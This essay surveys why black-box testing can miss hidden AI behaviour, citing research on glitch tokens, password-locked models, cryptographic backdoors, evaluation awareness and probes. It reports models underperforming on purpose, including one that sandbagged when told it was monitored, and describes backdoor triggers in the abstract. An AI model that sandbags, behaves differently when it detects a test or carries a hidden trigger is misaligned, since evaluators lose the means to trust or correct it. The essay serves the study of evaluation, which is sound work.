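Later models have glitch tokens too. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) analysed 7,895 of them from ten models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. It also tested every token in two open models and found that 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's failed. A token failed if the model couldn't repeat it, spell it or count its letters. Models often miscount letters in ordinary words, so these shares aren't comparable with the 2023 count. But some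 of the failures affect ordinary use. Given "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, one model described a game about building forts. It answered correctly when there was a space after "fort".

### Planted exceptions

Checking every token took 50,257 prompts, and checking every pair would take about 2.5 billion, so an exception that depends on a longer phrase is much harder to find by trying every possibility.

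In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues created such exceptions on purpose to test how well evaluators can bring out hidden abilities. Mahran (2026) reports in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that they trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The simplest extrapolation from answers given without the password would be that the model is weak, which is wrong. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations of the task often recovered the hidden ability.

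In 2025, Felix Hofstätter and colleagues tried methods that take fewer resources. Some of their models had passwords, and others had undergone "circuit-breaking", a kind of training that disrupts the internal processing behind an ability. According to Mahran, well-chosen prompts were enough to recover the abilities of both kinds on multiple-choice questions. When the task was to write code, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model.

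The researchers in these experiments had an advantage over someone running a real evaluation because they knew the ability was there. If they failed to recover it, they knew they needed a better method. An evaluator with an unfamiliar model can't tell whether the method failed or the model lacks the ability. Fine-tuning also needs demonstrations, which nobody can write for a task that no human expert can do.

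### The chance of meeting a trigger

A *trigger* is whatever feature of a prompt sets off the exception, such as the password or the word "SolidGoldMagikarp". If a share $\varepsilon$ of test prompts contain it, the chance that at least one of $m$ independently drawn prompts does follows the formula for repeated attempts:

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^m \le m\varepsilon$$

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events occurs can't exceed the sum of their chances. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger, the chance that a sample of 10,000 prompts includes one is at most 1%.

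| Share of prompts with the trigger | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 1 million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Missing a trigger in testing does little harm if the trigger is equally rare in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses the case Kaur warned about, in which a trigger is rare in tests but common in use. (A *black-box* evaluation uses only a model's inputs and outputs.) For example, a self-driving car's test data might include very little snow, while its owner lives where it snows constantly.

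Suppose a household chatbot has two versions. One never recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. The other does so whenever a prompt contains a certain trigger, which appears in one in a million test prompts but one in ten prompts from real users. The two versions otherwise give identical answers. After 10,000 test prompts, there is a 99% chance that the company has seen no difference between them, in which case it must give both the same estimate of how often they will give real users this dangerous advice. The true rates are 0% and 10%, so any single estimate is wrong by at least 5 percentage points for at least one version.

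Srivastava proves a general version of this. If $\delta$ is the share of prompts in use that contain the trigger and $L$ is the difference in the rate of harm between prompts with and without it, then for one of the two models the average error is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

For the chatbot this gives about 2.5 points, which is looser than the direct argument but holds for every method of estimation.

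The proof assumes that the company can't sample prompts from real use, and that the two versions behave identically on every prompt without the trigger. The second assumption is hard to meet, because an exception in a real network might slightly change the probabilities of other outputs. An evaluator who can see those probabilities might notice the change.

An evaluator could also choose each prompt based on earlier answers instead of drawing prompts at random. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help if the triggers are scattered randomly over the possible prompts. Earlier answers then give no hint about where the triggers are, so each new prompt still has a chance of $\varepsilon$ of containing one, and the chance that any of $m$ prompts contains one is at most $m\varepsilon$. But triggers scattered this way are, on average, as rare in use as in tests. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million,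 the company would miss about 1,000 dangerous answers in a billion, rather than 100 million.

### Triggers that no feasible search would find

A trigger can be common in use and still hidden from a clever search only with help from someone who knows where it is. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proves that some planted exceptions, or *backdoors*, are of this kind. According to Srivastava, whoever trains the model plants the backdoor with a pseudorandom function, a rule whose results look random to anyone without its secret key. Finding the backdoor through queries would then be as hard as breaking the cryptography.

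Srivastava proves a related result in which the people who send prompts after release hold the key. Every prompt they send contains the trigger, while an evaluator without the key has almost no chance of producing such a prompt in any feasible number of queries. The result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it fails if the evaluator has some way to compute the function that the trigger relies on.

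This poses little threat to most users of the household chatbot, because people who want to clean a mouldy bathroom don't hold the secret key and would never set off the exception by accident. The danger comes from a saboteur among the developers or an outsider who has obtained the key. The company can guard against both by controlling who trains the model and checking how they do it. The proofs rule out the general claim that enough clever testing would find any exception.

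### Behaviour that depends on the test

An exception can also depend on signs that the model is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines whether tests can establish that a model is *aligned*, meaning that it follows the intended objectives in every situation, not only in the tested ones. The main theorem states that they can't, given three assumptions: the evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations, the possible models include ones that respond to signs of a test, and two of the possible models behave alike in the tested situations but differently elsewhere.

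Most of the theorem's conclusion is already contained in its third assumption, and the theorem is essentially Goodman's problem again. It doesn't estimate how probable the badly behaved model is, but it usefully adds that more data from the same test may not help. If a model responds to something that every test prompt has in common, ten times as many of those prompts still won't show how it behaves when that feature is absent.

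Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a program that crosses a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails mark the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in use. One program avoids lava with or without guardrails. A second relies on the guardrails and fails when they are missing. A third takes the safe path where there are many guardrails and a risky shortcut where there are few, because it also favours shorter routes. All three look safe in the test, so it can't distinguish the first program from the second, which is merely fragile, or the third, which adapts its behaviour to the setting.

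The same paper also gives a more encouraging result. Let $I$ be the information, in natural units, that everything a model can see carries about whether it is in a test or in use. Let $V$ be the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any kind of output. If the two settings are equally likely beforehand, then

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

A model can't adapt to a difference between the test and use without evidence of it. If $I$, which measures this evidence, is 0.005, no kind of output can be more than 10 percentage points more common in use than in the test. An obvious giveaway has an $I$ of about 0.69, which is too high for the bound to rule anything out. The guarantee is hard to use for rare outputs, because limiting the difference in frequency to one in ten million would require an $I$ of at most $5 \times 10^{-15}$.

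### Can tests show that a model lacks an ability?

The earlier arguments for inability work only if the model was trying. Mahran argues that behaviour alone can't establish this, so tests can't set an upper limit on the model's ability unless the evaluator assumes it is cooperating.

The argument concerns which inputs a model or an evaluator can tell apart. Suppose a judge checks worked solutions to maths problems but reads only the final digit of each. A model that also reads the reasoning can ignore it and reply exactly as a model that reads only the digit would, so the judge can't tell the two models apart. But a model that mistakes every 8 for a 3 must give the same reply to two solutions that are identical except that one ends in 8 and the other in 3, so the judge will catch it after trying both.

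A model can therefore hide that it can tell two things apart, but it can't fake this ability if it lacks it. In this example, a judge who treated failure as a sign of concealment would accuse the model with poor eyesight of hiding something and clear the one that was. Mahran proves that if a model behaves exactly as a weaker one would on every prompt, no evaluator who sees only behaviour can tell them apart, so a better judge helps only if the imitation is imperfect.

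The proof shows that a perfect imitation is possible in principle, but not that any real model could or would carry one out. The model would have to predict the weaker model's answer to every prompt, including its mistakes. By this standard, the models that Hofstätter and colleagues unlocked with prompts were imperfect imitators. Mahran also acknowledges that a model able to copy its prompt can tell all prompts apart, so its wrong answers must come from some weakness other than the kind his theory describes. Most language models can copy their prompts, which makes the half of the theory about catching weak models less useful in practice.

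### Do models recognise tests?

The theorems show what could happen if models respond to signs of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured whether they do, using 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged whether each of 500 chat conversations came from an evaluation or from real use. The paper scored the answers by *AUROC*, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5.

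Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. A tenfold increase in model size added only about 0.07, while training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17.

These scores may overstate how well the models recognise tests. Tests often have a distinctive format, such as a list of multiple-choice options, and a model could be responding to the format. Nayan and colleagues therefore used 5,733 prompts that included real requests written like tests and tests written like casual messages. The best score fell to 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score dropped from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing, because it labelled nearly everything in a test format as a test.

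A model that responds to the format of test prompts is nearly as troublesome for an evaluator as one that responds to being tested, since either response can make a test unrepresentative. If the model is responding to format, the evaluator can rewrite the prompts in the style of ordinary messages, but this would do little if the model recognised tests by their content.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Nayan and colleagues gave 200 harmful requests to 35 models with various introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Because these opposite cues lowered average compliance by similar amounts, the results are clearer evidence that models are sensitive to wording than that they behave better for graders.

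Some individual changes were much larger. Calling the situation hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 percentage points. Of the 140 changes across all models and introductions, 21 were statistically significant when a language model judged the answers, but only one was significant when a list of keywords was used instead. In a separate comparison of 2,587 pairs of prompts, one model refused 16.5% of tasks described as real and 10.7% of the same tasks described as hypothetical. Its rate of outright compliance hardly changed (11.2% against 11.4%), because ambiguous replies replaced most of the lost refusals.

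These experiments used fairly small models that anyone can download. The results don't show how often the largest commercial models recognise tests, or what they do when they recognise one.

### Three ways to look for exceptions

The company could test its chatbot on questions from real users. If these prompts reach the model in the same form as live ones, with the same system prompt and tools, the test avoids the difference between test and use that the snow example depends on, and $I$ is close to zero in Santos-Grueiro's bound.

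The simplest extrapolation also assumes that future users will resemble past ones. Srivastava shows that if the probability of any set of prompts differs by at most $\tau$ between the sample and future use, the estimated rate of harm can shift by at most $\tau L$. A change of 2% in what people ask could shift the rate by up to 2 percentage points, or 20 million answers in a billion. The true effect would usually be far smaller, but without some reason to think it is, the company can't support a claim that the rate is one in ten million. A sample of 10,000 prompts is also still likely to miss a trigger that appears in one real prompt in a million.

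Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that a model has but doesn't show, as it did with the passwords. This works only if the evaluator knows which ability to look for and a little training brings it out without creating it. Fine-tuning helps less with harmful behaviour that depends on an unknown trigger, because training a chatbot to discuss cleaning products wouldn't reveal which phrase makes it recommend a poisonous mixture.

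Cameron Tice and colleagues (2025) used a cruder method, adding random noise to models' weights. Mahran reports that noise normally makes a model worse. But when models had been instructed to underperform, some noise improved their scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and test. The noise probably disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the ability. The method therefore assumes that noise disrupts underperformance more easily than ability, which may not be true for difficult tasks.

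Rumbelow and Watkins noticed glitch tokens in the model's weights before they saw any odd output. *GlitchProber* (2024) found that these tokens also produce abnormal activity inside a model, and used this to screen a vocabulary in 40% less time than existing methods. To screen this way, an evaluator needs the model's weights and has to know what abnormal activity looks like.

Internal states can carry information that a model's answers don't. Nayan and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's activity, to separate test prompts from others. The probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts for which the models' own answers were worse than chance. But probes can also rely on format. Nayan and colleagues cite work by Devbunova, which found that probes trained in the usual way mainly detect format, and that training on prompts with format and purpose separated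 recovers a real signal.

A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence because, as Mahran points out, it may give the same reading for two internal states that the model treats differently. Using a probe also doesn't remove the need for realistic prompts. In Srivastava's analysis, even a perfect probe needs about 39,500 prompts from real use, and as many from tests, to guarantee an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. By the same kind of calculation, a company that had prompts from real use could get the same guarantee by running the chatbot on about 740 of them and judging the answers directly. Probes are more useful for finding exceptions that no available prompt would trigger.

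### Exceptions that nobody planned

Srivastava says explicitly that the theorems concern worst cases and don't imply that ordinary models contain such triggers. An exception that depends on a secret key is very unlikely to arise by accident, because training would have to produce a precise and complicated rule that doesn't help the model predict its training text. Networks' bias towards simple functions also makes such a rule less likely, so far as that bias carries over to large models.

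Other exceptions arise by accident, including hundreds of glitch tokens, which occur where the model had little training text to learn from. A model could also learn to respond differently to the format of tests without anyone intending it, because format is easy to learn and the training text may well include published tests.

There is some evidence that models can underperform in a way that looks deliberate even when nobody trained them to. In one of Tice and colleagues' experiments, as Mahran describes it, the researchers prompted Mistral Large to do its best, but a developer's note gave it an incentive to do badly. It underperformed, then returned to full performance when the researchers removed a phrase saying that someone was monitoring its answers. The experiment tested one model in an artificial situation, and the researchers didn't establish why it behaved that way. But the result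 shows that an exception can depend on a meaningful feature of the situation without anyone having trained the model to respond to a password.

An evaluator can use these causes to decide where to look for exceptions. The household chatbot is more likely to produce one when a question is in Welsh, or is about a cleaning product launched after the chatbot was trained, than when a question contains an arbitrary number such as 4,817. If the 1,000 test questions were all in tidy English, the company should also try some with the spelling mistakes and half-finished sentences that real users type.
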